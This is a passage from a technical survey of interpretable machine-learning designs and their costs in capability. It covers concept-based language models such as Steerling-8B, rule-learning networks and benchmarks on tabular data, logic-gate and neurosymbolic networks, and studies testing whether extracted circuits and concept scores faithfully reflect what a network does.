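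Guide Labs also used its small models to predict the loss of Steerling-8B. A fit that includes a lower limit on loss predicted 2.61, a simple power law predicted 2.25, and the actual loss was 2.72. The first prediction is fairly good for such a long extrapolation, although the miss of 0.11 corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in compute at the measured exponent, and more if the curve has flattened. The forecast shows that a company can plan the training of a concept model, but it can't show how much better an ordinary model would have done because it uses only losses from concept models.

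### Comparison with other open models

The claim that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of its peers rests on seven benchmarks. Its average score is 51.6, and the mean for six other open models is 57.8. Guide Labs estimates that those models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The last column below leaves out GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems:

| Model | Compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven | Average without GSM8K |
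|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

Steerling-8B is ahead of two older models and 14% to 23% behind the other four, a spread that the average does not show. LLaDA, the only other diffusion model in the table and so the closest match in architecture, used about twice the compute and scored ten points higher. That result does not support the claim that Steerling-8B leads models with comparable budgets.

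Better data explains much of Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, and the lead disappears when GSM8K is excluded. After the main training run, Steerling-8B scored 14.0% on GSM8K, about the same as LLaMA2's 13.1%. Guide Labs then trained it further on a mixture rich in math and code, and its score rose to 44.4%. In a preliminary test of different mixtures, 10 billion tokens of a math-heavy mixture raised the score to 44.1%, while the same amount of pure code lowered it to 8.6%. The choice of data changed the score by more than 35 points with the same architecture. The main training text was also a modern, heavily filtered collection that Guide Labs chose for its strong benchmark results, and about 40% of it was synthetic questions and answers.

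Other choices hurt the model's performance. Training masked too many tokens in its later stages, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak before further training restored it. Guide Labs attributes the drop to the masking schedule, not the concepts. The benchmark results therefore reflect data, training method and architecture together. They make a very large loss of capability from the concept module unlikely, but they can't show whether the multiplier is 1 or 3.

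### What a reader can and cannot see

Guide Labs reports that its models become easier to interpret as they grow. With more compute, the small models detected named concepts more accurately, kept them more separate from the unnamed ones and used the residual less. The words that each concept promotes also matched its name more closely. For Steerling-8B, a language model judge rated this match 3.77 out of 5. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of size and data. Larger models mainly detect and separate concepts better, while more training text improves the match between concepts and their names. These trends are encouraging, but they measure how well the module does what it was trained to do, not how much of the rest of the network anyone understands.

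The exact sum explains only the last step. A 32-layer transformer computes h, which determines which concepts are active, and its weights are as hard to read as any other transformer's. In the example about savings, a reader can see that "Risk and Danger" raised the score for "risk" but not why the transformer activated that concept. Guide Labs acknowledges this limit and states that its definition of interpretability does not require every neuron or attention head to be understandable. A concept's activation can also carry information that its name does not describe, a problem known as concept leakage.

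Knowing each concept's effect on the next token does not make the model's behavior easy to control. In the company's own tests, steering the model with a concept's internal vector scored 1.15 on a 0-to-2 scale that combines relevance and fluency. Describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.16 at an earlier stage of training.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to use Steerling-8B's concepts to correct its medical errors. They gave the model descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognized those who needed urgent care. It missed 85 of 132 dangerous cases written by a physician. They then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with correct detection. Their best setting, which switched these concepts off, made the model catch 17 of the cases it had missed but miss 25 of the 47 it had caught. Switching off random concepts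 made it catch 26 and miss 29, so choosing concepts by this association gave no advantage.

The test covers only one difficult task, and Basu and colleagues judged the answers by searching for keywords, which can misclassify long replies. They also describe the whole concept library as medical, but Guide Labs classifies only 8% of the concepts as medical. Still, the test illustrates that knowing how a concept affects the next token is different from knowing which concept caused a wrong decision.

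Steerling-8B falls short of rule extraction. For each token, its readable part is a weighted sum over at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts. A list of every named concept's effect on every token in the vocabulary would have about 3.4 billion entries and would still lack the conditions that a rule needs, such as which words in the prompt activate a concept.

Most of the concepts are also topics, not steps like those in a program or automaton. If the model adds 19 and 22, an active concept for arithmetic may help explain why it writes a number, but doesn't show how it carries the 1. To recover that procedure, researchers would have to analyze the transformer itself, using the same methods they use on ordinary models.

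## Rule-based and neurosymbolic models on tables and images

Guide Labs had to teach its language model a list of named concepts, but many data tables already have named concepts as columns. An analyst understands a column headed "number of prior offenses", so a rule about it needs no further interpretation. The claim that making a model readable doesn't reduce its capability rests mainly on data of this kind.

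### A network whose weights become conditions

*Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a network that learns logical rules directly. (This is a different group from the Wang and Zhang who extracted automata from recurrent networks.) One example task is predicting which customers will accept a savings deposit that a bank offers by telephone.

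The first layer of this Rule-based Representation Learner, or RRL, turns numbers into yes-or-no conditions. It compares each number with bounds chosen at random before training, such as "balance above −122.5". The next layers combine conditions with "and" or "or". Every possible connection has a weight w between 0 and 1, and an "and" unit computes

AND = (1 − w₁(1 − h₁)) · (1 − w₂(1 − h₂)) · …

Here h is 1 if a condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A weight of 0 makes a factor equal to 1, so the unit ignores that condition. A weight of 1 makes the factor equal to h, so the whole product is 0 if that condition fails. An "or" unit computes 1 − (1 − w₁h₁)(1 − w₂h₂)…, where the weights play the same role.

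With invented weights, one unit could treat a married customer of 30 like this:

| Condition | Holds? | Weight | Factor | Rounded weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Older than 36 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Last campaign succeeded | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

The unit's output is 0.8. Rounding its weights at 0.5 removes the condition on age and leaves the rule "married and last campaign succeeded", which outputs 1.

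Rounding only at the end of training can ruin a network, as happened to many Transformer Programs. The RRL avoids this by running the rounded and unrounded versions together at every step. It measures the error of the rounded version, then uses the unrounded version to work out how to change the weights:

θ_new = θ − η · (∂L/∂Y_rounded) · (∂Y_unrounded/∂θ)

θ stands for the weights, η for the learning rate, L for the loss of the rounded version and Y for each version's output. As with other all-or-nothing choices, the rounded version alone would give training almost no guidance.

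In the unrounded version, products of many terms shrink toward zero, as in multiplicative recurrences, and the training signal shrinks with them. Wang and colleagues therefore pass each product v through the function 1/(1 − ln v), which leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but raises 0.007 to about 0.17.

A final layer adds up the rules, each with its own weight. To read the network, a person sorts the rules by weight and traces each one back to the columns. In the bank example, the top rule has a weight of 0.995 and applies when all of these hold:

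- the balance is between −122.5 and 2,606.1;
- the customer is married;
- the bank has made fewer than five calls in this campaign;
- the last campaign succeeded with this customer;
- the bank had contacted the customer before that.

The rules are the rounded network itself, so their fidelity is perfect. Reading all of them is harder, because the most accurate versions contain many rules with small weights that slightly adjust the score. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with the rules that have large weights and ignoring the rest, but the large-weight rules alone only approximate the model.

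### Thirteen data sets

Wang and colleagues compared the RRL with simpler readable models and with opaque ones on 13 data sets. XGBoost, the strongest rival, is a boosted-tree method. It adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it, which makes it accurate but hard to read. CORELS is the algorithm that found the three-line rule list for predicting arrests. These are accuracies in percent on six of the data sets:

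| Data set | RRL | CORELS | Logistic regression | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census data | 85.7 | 80.0 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 86.1 |
| Bank marketing | 90.6 | 88.3 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 90.9 |
| Chess endgames | 82.0 | 32.4 | 36.1 | 77.1 | 85.4 |
| Activity from phone sensors | 98.0 | 61.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 99.3 |
| Types of Facebook page | 90.5 | 41.3 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 88.0 |
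| Pictures of clothing | 89.2 | 49.1 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 90.7 |

Averaged over all 13 datasets, the RRL scores only 0.2 percentage points below XGBoost. It equals or beats the neural network on 11 of them, though that network was a plain one and scored oddly low on some easy datasets.

CORELS does far worse, trailing XGBoost by 20.6 points on average. Much of that gap comes from data sets with many classes, which a short rule list handles poorly. On the six data sets with only two classes, the average gap is 4.6 points. The capability lost therefore depends on the type of readable model, and differs greatly between a list of three rules and a network of several hundred.

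Accuracy also understates some gaps. About 88% of the bank's customers refused the deposit, so a model that always predicted refusal would match CORELS's accuracy. Averaging the F1 score over the two classes gives the rare acceptances as much weight as the refusals. On this measure, CORELS scores 66.9, XGBoost 74.7 and the RRL 76.3.

### Larger comparisons

According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand showed in the 2000s that simple models for tables often reach over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of data sets. Opaque models have since become much stronger.

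Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built a stricter benchmark, *TabArena*. They kept 51 of the 1,053 data sets they examined from earlier studies, rejecting duplicates, artificial data and tables made from images, among others. They tested most methods with 200 random settings and also combined each method's best versions.

Their readable entrant is the Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM. It predicts with a sum of separate functions, most of which depend on a single column, plus some for pairs of columns:

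score = f₁(age) + f₂(priors) + f₃(age, priors) + …

A reader can plot each function and see, for example, how the score changes between the ages of 20 and 30. The functions are curves, not if-then rules, but each is a lookup table that a person could apply by hand. Averaging several EBMs gives another sum of such functions, so it doesn't make the model opaque in principle.

*TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on a newer model, gives the leaderboard as of October 2026. The Elo rating comes from chess. A lead of 400 points means that a method should win on ten data sets for every one it loses. The last column shows how far the best method's error on each data set falls below the listed method's, on average:

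| Method | Elo | Best method's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,476 | 15.1% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

By these ratings, the EBM should beat LightGBM on about 29% of data sets. Based on the last column, LightGBM's error is only about 4% lower, so if the EBM's error were 10%, LightGBM's would be about 9.6%. The gap between the two methods is 365 Elo points when the answer is a number and 114 when it is a category.

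The gap between the EBM and the best models is much larger. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables, often artificial ones. It takes a new table's training rows as input and predicts the remaining rows without further training. The EBM should beat the best of these models on only about 2% of data sets, and the foundation model's error is roughly 17% lower. In 2025, Erickson and colleagues found that the best method's error was 14.4% below the EBM's, so the gap has grown in little more than a year. Some of that growth comes from comparing more models, which improves the best result on each data set. Still, the claim that readable models match the state of the art on tables is harder to defend now than it was in 2018.

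Rule lists and sparse trees are not on this leaderboard. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 data sets but did not include an opaque method for comparison. The EBM came first again. On tasks with numerical answers, a search for short formulas did about as well. On classification tasks, most of the other methods were hard to rank by performance, and none was reliably second best.

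Billa and colleagues also tested an algorithm that searches for the best sparse tree. It produced trees with far fewer branches and slightly lower accuracy than the ordinary method, and took about 100 times as long to train. OpenAI's lower estimate for weight-sparse language models is also a factor of 100, but the slowdown matters little in practice here because each final training run was limited to five minutes.

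### Small averages and large losses

An average over data sets is a poor guide to any one of them. *XNNTab* (2025) compares its own readable neural network with older methods on seven data sets. Its network separates hidden values into features with a sparse autoencoder. The gaps below are in percentage points of accuracy for the first two rows and of F1 for the others:

| Source | Readable model | Data sets | Average gap to XGBoost | Range |
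|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | RRL | 13 | 0.2 | 2.5 ahead to 3.4 behind |
| Wang and colleagues | CORELS | 13 | 20.6 | 0.5 to 53.0 behind |
| *XNNTab* | XNNTab | 7 | 1.9 | 0.2 ahead to 6.4 behind |
| *XNNTab* | Decision tree | 7 | 6.9 | 1.5 to 19.0 behind |
| *XNNTab* | Logistic regression | 7 | 24.7 | 1.5 to 61.6 behind |

Logistic regression is within four points of XGBoost on three of the seven data sets and more than 40 points behind on three others. Someone who had seen only the first three would conclude that a weighted sum of the columns was good enough. In the 2025 leaderboard, a tuned EBM had a middling rank overall but was the best of all methods on one of the 51 data sets.

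The results also depend on how much of the model has to be readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) replaces the last stage of a foundation model with a weighted vote among the training rows, so a reader can see which rows decided a prediction. On 55 data sets, this lowered average accuracy by at most 0.12 points compared with an opaque last stage. Like Steerling-8B's sum over concepts, the vote explains only the final step. The network still determines which rows count as similar, and that part is as hard to read as before.

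### Why recidivism is an easy case

The best-known case of a readable model matching an opaque one is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again, where the CORELS rule list does as well as COMPAS. This result is weak evidence on its own, because COMPAS might be a poor model.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested this in 2018 on about 7,200 defendants from the same county. COMPAS was right 65.4% of the time, and a logistic regression that used only age and the number of prior convictions was right 66.8% of the time. They also trained a more flexible nonlinear classifier on seven inputs, which was right 65.2% of the time, so the simple model's similar accuracy to COMPAS is not explained by COMPAS being a weak baseline.

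The likely reason is noise, which Rudin links to large Rashomon sets. A table of age and past offenses barely reflects jobs, friends, policing and luck, so simple and complex models reach the same low limit on accuracy. About 45% of these defendants were arrested again, so always predicting "no arrest" would be right about 55% of the time. Every model in the comparison misclassified about a third of the defendants.

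### When the inputs have no meaning of their own

Short rules work on these records because people have already done much of the learning. For example, a clerk reduced a long criminal history to one number that bears directly on the outcome being predicted.

The phone-sensor data shows the same effect with more columns. Engineers computed its 561 columns from short stretches of motion data, as averages, frequencies and similar summaries. With those columns, plain logistic regression is right 98.3% of the time, one percentage point behind XGBoost.

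The six columns in the chess data give the positions of two kings and a rook, and the task is to predict how many moves the stronger side needs to win. Each column is easy to understand, such as the one for the white king's file, but the answer depends on where the three pieces stand relative to each other. Logistic regression gets 36.1% and CORELS 32.4%. The RRL gets 82.0% because it can build rules from many combinations of positions, with an average of seven conditions per rule.

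In an image, a single pixel has no fixed meaning. Fashion-MNIST contains small grayscale pictures of clothing, each with 784 pixels. A rule for classifying them has conditions such as "pixel 300 is darker than a given threshold". If a shirt moves one pixel to the left, the same condition tests a different part of the shirt.

Suppose a rule has to detect one pattern of 3 × 3 pixels anywhere in a 28 × 28 image. The pattern fits in 26 × 26 = 676 positions, so the rule needs 676 alternatives with nine conditions each, or 6,084 conditions. A convolutional network, the usual design for images, stores the nine weights once and applies them at every position. It then combines small features into larger ones, such as collars and sleeves. Rules for text have the same problem, since the condition "the seventh word is *not*" stops being useful once someone adds a word at the start.

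The RRL's rules for clothing images average 34.5 conditions, compared with fewer than seven for most of the tables. Wang and colleagues could still draw the ten most important rules for each class as a picture, which showed that the network separates T-shirts from pullovers by their sleeves. The rules don't include the concept of a sleeve, so a person had to recognize it in the picture. *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* (2023), a later paper on the same network, describes the design as limited to structured data.

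The accuracy gap on these pictures is also larger than it appears in the table. The RRL was 1.5 points behind XGBoost, but boosted trees are a weak baseline for images because they, like the RRL, treat each pixel as a separate column. Good convolutional networks reach about 96% on Fashion-MNIST, nearly seven points above the RRL.

Erickson and colleagues excluded tables made from images from TabArena, which made the benchmark fairer to ordinary uses of tabular data. The modest gaps between models on TabArena therefore apply only where somebody has already chosen useful columns.

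### Networks made of logic gates

Logic-gate networks, which Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2022, get closer to the accuracy of ordinary neural networks on images by giving up short rules. Each unit takes two bits and outputs one, so it must be one of 16 possible gates, such as "and", "or" or "exactly one of the two".

During training, each unit is a mixture of all 16 gates, and the gates work on numbers between 0 and 1:

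- a AND b = ab
- a OR b = a + b − ab
- a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

The last formula is the one the Discrete Transformer found for parity. Training adjusts the proportions of the mixture but not the wiring, which is chosen at random at the start. After training, each unit keeps only its most probable gate. Each class has its own group of output gates, and the network assigns an image to the class whose group outputs the most 1s.

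CIFAR-10 is a standard test with small color photographs of ten kinds of object. The first logic-gate networks were right on about 62% of its images with some five million gates, roughly what ordinary networks without convolution achieve. In 2024 Petersen and colleagues added convolution, which reuses the same small tree of gates across the image:

| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logic gates, no convolution (2022) | about 62% |
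| Logic gates with convolution, 61 million gates (2024) | 86.3% |
| Ordinary residual network (2015) | about 93.6% |
| Best large pretrained networks | over 99% |

The convolutional version still makes about twice as many errors as an ordinary network from 2015, but it runs extremely fast on suitable chips, which was the main purpose of the design.

The finished network is an exact logical description of its own behavior, with no approximations or decimals. A computer can run it or search it for particular errors, but a person can't read it. Going through its 61 million gates at one per second would take almost two years without a break, and the reader would learn only that one unnamed bit is the "and" of two other unnamed bits. The exact rules are unreadable because they are built on thresholds of pixel brightness, and no gate in between has to represent anything a person would recognize.

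### Letting a neural network supply the symbols

In a neurosymbolic system, a neural network turns pixels into symbols, and explicit rules compute the answer from those symbols. DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a well-known example. One of its tasks is to add two handwritten digits after training on pairs of images labeled only with their sum.

The network assigns probabilities to the digits in each picture, and a logic program adds them. Suppose it gives the first picture a 90% chance of being a 3 and 10% of being an 8, and the second an 80% chance of being a 5 and 20% of being a 6. The possible sums are

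| First digit | Second digit | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 5 | 13 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 | 0.02 |

If the correct sum is 8, training raises the probability of every pair of digits that adds up to 8. Over many examples, the network learns to read digits, because no other reading fits all the sums.

The rule for addition is one line long and always right, so every wrong answer comes from a misread image of a digit. If the network reads 99% of digits correctly, it gets both digits right 98% of the time when adding two one-digit numbers, but gets all 20 digits right only 82% of the time when adding two ten-digit numbers. A developer who wants fewer errors has to improve the neural part, which is an ordinary convolutional network and no easier to interpret than any other.

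The symbols can also be wrong while the answers are right, a failure that Emanuele Marconato and colleagues call a reasoning shortcut. Suppose the pictures show only 0s and 1s, and the training labels record whether the two digits differ. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 gets every label right, because swapping both digits never changes whether they differ. The rule would look correct and the test accuracy would be perfect, but the system would fail if its digit reader were reused for addition. Labeling the individual digits in a few pictures would expose the swap.

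## Whether the extracted rules describe what the network does

A readable architecture is worth a loss of capability only if the rules extracted from it describe what the network does. The case for weight-sparse transformers depends on small circuits. In February 2026, Drori published a replication that tested whether such circuits are faithful to the full model.

### Circuits that the full model does not use

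Drori trained sparse and dense models on children's stories and repeated OpenAI's pruning method, which disables as many units as possible while the model still does well on one task. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss, which matches OpenAI's main result. On the third, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

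Drori then pruned for a task that the model does not perform. In the ordinary task, the model reads a name and an action and continues with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring. But because pruning can find a circuit for a task the model doesn't perform, finding a small circuit is weak evidence of how the model performs a task.

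The circuits for real tasks also differed from the full model. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the end of the text to the name. One pruned circuit lacked the parts that compute this pattern, so its head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its remaining units were almost inactive except at names. Other units responded to different things in the two models. For example, one unit separated questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question.

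Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him", the pronoun for the first name. Drori pruned the model using only examples in which the two names had different genders. Either of two rules gives the right pronoun on these examples, using the gender of the first name or using the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right on 89% of such sentences and on 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached a low loss. Many of the circuits from those runs were almost always wrong when the names had the same gender.

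Layer normalization explains part of the problem. Disabling most units shrinks the activations, and normalization then scales up what is left, so a few units can have the effect of many. When Drori held the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They generalized better to same-gender names in one model but worse in a smaller one, so this change alone does not solve the problem.

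Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training itself is promising. The replication also disabled units by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their average activation. Zeroing usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful ones, with around 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues also checked that disabling a circuit's nodes severely impairs performance on the task. This shows that the nodes matter, but the circuit could still omit other parts that the model uses.

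### Stricter ways to disable units

In a comment on the replication, a researcher who works on decomposing networks suggested that pruning goes wrong because, in a large network, a search can disable units whose effects happen to cancel. Suppose three units add 2, 3 and −3 to the score for a word. Disabling the last two leaves the score at 2, so a circuit with only the first unit looks complete. Disabling only the third raises the score to 5, which shows that the circuit left something out.

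The comment proposed disabling subsets of the units outside the circuit, chosen either at random or by an adversary to do the most damage. The adversary should have to choose one subset for a whole batch of texts. Otherwise it could exploit random noise in individual texts and break even a correct circuit.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) build a similar requirement into a method for splitting a network's weights into simple components. Any subset that includes the important components must reproduce the network's output. There are too many subsets to try them all, so training samples some at random and searches for those that reproduce the output worst. They applied the method to an ordinary language model with 67 million parameters and used the resulting components to change by hand how it predicts emoticons. This kind of test does not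 require sparse weights, so researchers could apply it to both sparse and dense models.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) found with image classifiers that the details of a test can reverse its result. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer, retrained it to recover accuracy, and extracted circuits for 100 kinds of object. Each circuit was meant to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and Zhang limited normalization so that it would not amplify the remaining units. Zhang then trimmed the circuits for each kind of object to the smallest size at which they agreed equally well with their models.

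Measured this way, the sparse models' circuits had slightly more nodes than the dense model's. The dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of its 74,160 nodes on average, and the main sparse models' circuits were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger. They contained about a third or a ninth as many weights, but that was because pruning had removed weights throughout the models. Without the limit on normalization, the sparse models' circuits would have looked smaller.

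Another experiment supports the circuits. In a model pruned without retraining, Zhang restored the missing weights inside the circuit for one kind of object. This undid most of the damage for that kind, far more than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere did. Zhang's results show that a model with fewer weights doesn't necessarily make simpler decisions. They don't contradict OpenAI's results, because Zhang removed weights from an already trained image model, while Gao and colleagues trained language models to be sparse.

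### Testing one weight at a time

Another way to avoid misleading circuits is to disable a single weight and leave the rest of the network intact. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did this for a sample of nonzero weights in two sparse and two dense language models. For each weight, they found the places in a text where disabling it changed the predictions most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python conditions describing what those places had in common, such as "the token is *import* or *from*".

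They tested each condition by removing the weight everywhere except where the condition held, and then doing the reverse. Suppose removing a weight entirely raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only at "import" and "from" leaves a rise of 0.0001, so the condition recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.0009, a recovery of 10%. The score is

score = min(recovery where the condition holds, 1 − recovery elsewhere)

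which is 0.90 here. A weight passed if its best condition scored at least 0.75 and held at no more than half of all positions. The strictest test rescored the condition on ten new samples of text and required a reliably high average. The shares of nonzero weights that passed were:

| Model | Text used to write the condition | One new sample | Ten new samples, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
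| Drori's sparse model, children's stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, children's stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, mixed text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Comparing the percentages understates the difference, because about 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero and do nothing. At these rates, about 985,000 of every million weights in the dense model would lack a reliable description, compared with only about 18,000 of every million in the sparse model.

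This is better evidence for sparse training than small circuits are, since the test makes it hard for a search to find effects that cancel. Still, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the strict test. Some may have failed only because the conditions were too simple. Most conditions depend on one token or its neighbors, and none could express "inside an open string". The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to 30 points, although the four models ranked the same.

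The conditions also specify when a weight matters but not what it computes. One neuron in OpenAI's model detects numbers, and its nine input weights have conditions such as "one-digit number" and "two-digit number". A reader would still have to work out how the network combines them. All the test samples came from the same kind of text, so it is unknown whether the descriptions hold on unfamiliar text.

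### Concept scores that carry more than their names

Concept leakage, in which a concept's score carries information beyond what its name describes, can occur through small, easily missed differences between scores. For example, a network that grades knee X-rays might output 0.8 for "bone spurs" when the disease is moderate and 0.9 when it is severe. Both scores correctly indicate bone spurs, but the final stage can infer the severity from the difference. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model encodes a basketball team's name in the score for "young" and uses it to predict "male".

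Accuracy alone does not reveal leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, and both got every concept and every answer right. They then replaced the predicted concept scores with the true values, which should not reduce accuracy. One model still got every answer right, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points because its final stage relied on information in the predicted scores that the true values don't contain.

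Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For concept i,

leakage_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ_i is the predicted score, c_i the true value, y the answer, I the mutual information and H(y) the uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the answer is "yes" if either of two independent concepts is present, and each is present half the time. The true value of the first concept then removes 38% of the uncertainty about the answer. If its predicted score fully determines the answer, the leakage is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. A second measure applies the same calculation to the information one concept's score contains about another concept.

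Leakage was greater when training put little weight on the concept labels, when the list of concepts was incomplete, and when the final stage was too simple for the task. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 and training the final stage separately on true values prevents leakage, but the model then can't use anything missing from its list of concepts.

A low leakage score does not prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, and the one with almost no leakage predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

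Several training methods reduce leakage or its effects. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalizes concepts for carrying information about the input that they don't need, and reports less leakage and higher accuracy across six kinds of concept model. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) studies models with a second channel for information that the named concepts don't cover. Penalizing reliance on that channel makes the models easier to interpret, but with a trade-off in accuracy.

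Some researchers think that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports on models trained to identify bird species with only 22 named concepts. A model without leakage was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for one with 500 extra unnamed values. Training also rewarded the second model for correct answers when its concept scores were replaced with true values. With this training, it detected the concepts about as well as the model without leakage, gave most weight to nearly the same ones, and improved when people corrected its concept scores.

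*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage don't guarantee that corrections help. People rarely correct every concept, and correcting only some can make the answer worse. For example, suppose a model identifies a species by counting how many of two traits a bird has, and the bird has exactly one. If the model misses that trait and wrongly reports the other, the count is still right. Correcting only the false report makes the count wrong. Verghese and colleagues greatly reduced such harm without reducing accuracy by penalizing corrections that raise the loss.

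### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Sparse autoencoders and sparse models bridged to dense ones are simplified stand-ins for the network people want to understand. Barez and colleagues warn that a stand-in may contain features and circuits the original lacks. Conversely, finding no circuit for deception in the stand-in would not show that the original has none.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested simplified versions of trained transformers on new kinds of input. They trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep. They then simplified the vectors that determine attention, either by keeping only a few dimensions or by clustering the vectors, as researchers do to extract automata from recurrent networks.

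With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. The simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the original needed.

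A simplified model can also make the original look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues let the attention head attend to only one position, the simplified model matched the original closely except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better than the original's accuracy of about 75%. The extracted automaton that classified 200-symbol strings perfectly was misleading in the same way, because the network it was extracted from failed on them.

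The problem also appeared in four-layer models trained on Java code. Simplifying one attention head lowered agreement with the original to 75% on words repeated from earlier in a Java function, and to as low as 61% in other programming languages. But there was no noticeable gap on Java code with deeper nesting.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's internals on familiar data reveal what it will do on new data. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data perfectly, one accepting any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the other accepting only properly nested strings. The rules classify "())(" differently because it has two of each parenthesis but isn't properly nested.

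Some attention heads marked the places where a string violated proper nesting. Networks with such heads on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on new ones, so the interpretation predicted behavior. Li and colleagues then replaced the attention patterns with uniform attention. Networks with one type of these heads followed the rule less often, but networks with a more common type followed it more often, so the common type had worked against the rule even though its presence predicted that a network would follow it.

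An interpretation can therefore predict behavior without being faithful. The experiment also shows why tests on familiar data are not enough. Uniform attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but substantially changed behavior on new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). These predictions came from comparing many networks whose possible rules were known, which is much easier than predicting what a single large model will do.

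### Comparing designs at equal faithfulness

These failures affect how researchers should measure capability loss. In the bird experiment, a readable model that allowed leakage was almost 26 points more accurate than one that did not. Concept bottlenecks would therefore appear to lose much less accuracy relative to an ordinary network if researchers tested the leaky model instead of the strict one. Either result is of little use without a measure of how faithful the concepts are.

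Gao and colleagues also matched their sparse-weight models on loss rather than on the faithfulness of the circuits, so some of the 16-fold difference in circuit size could come from what the pruning left out. Few studies match faithfulness or even fidelity. Zhang's study does, and it reports that *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* also compared circuits at matched fidelity and found smaller ones in its sparse factors. Neither study measured the compute multiplier of training a readable language model from scratch.

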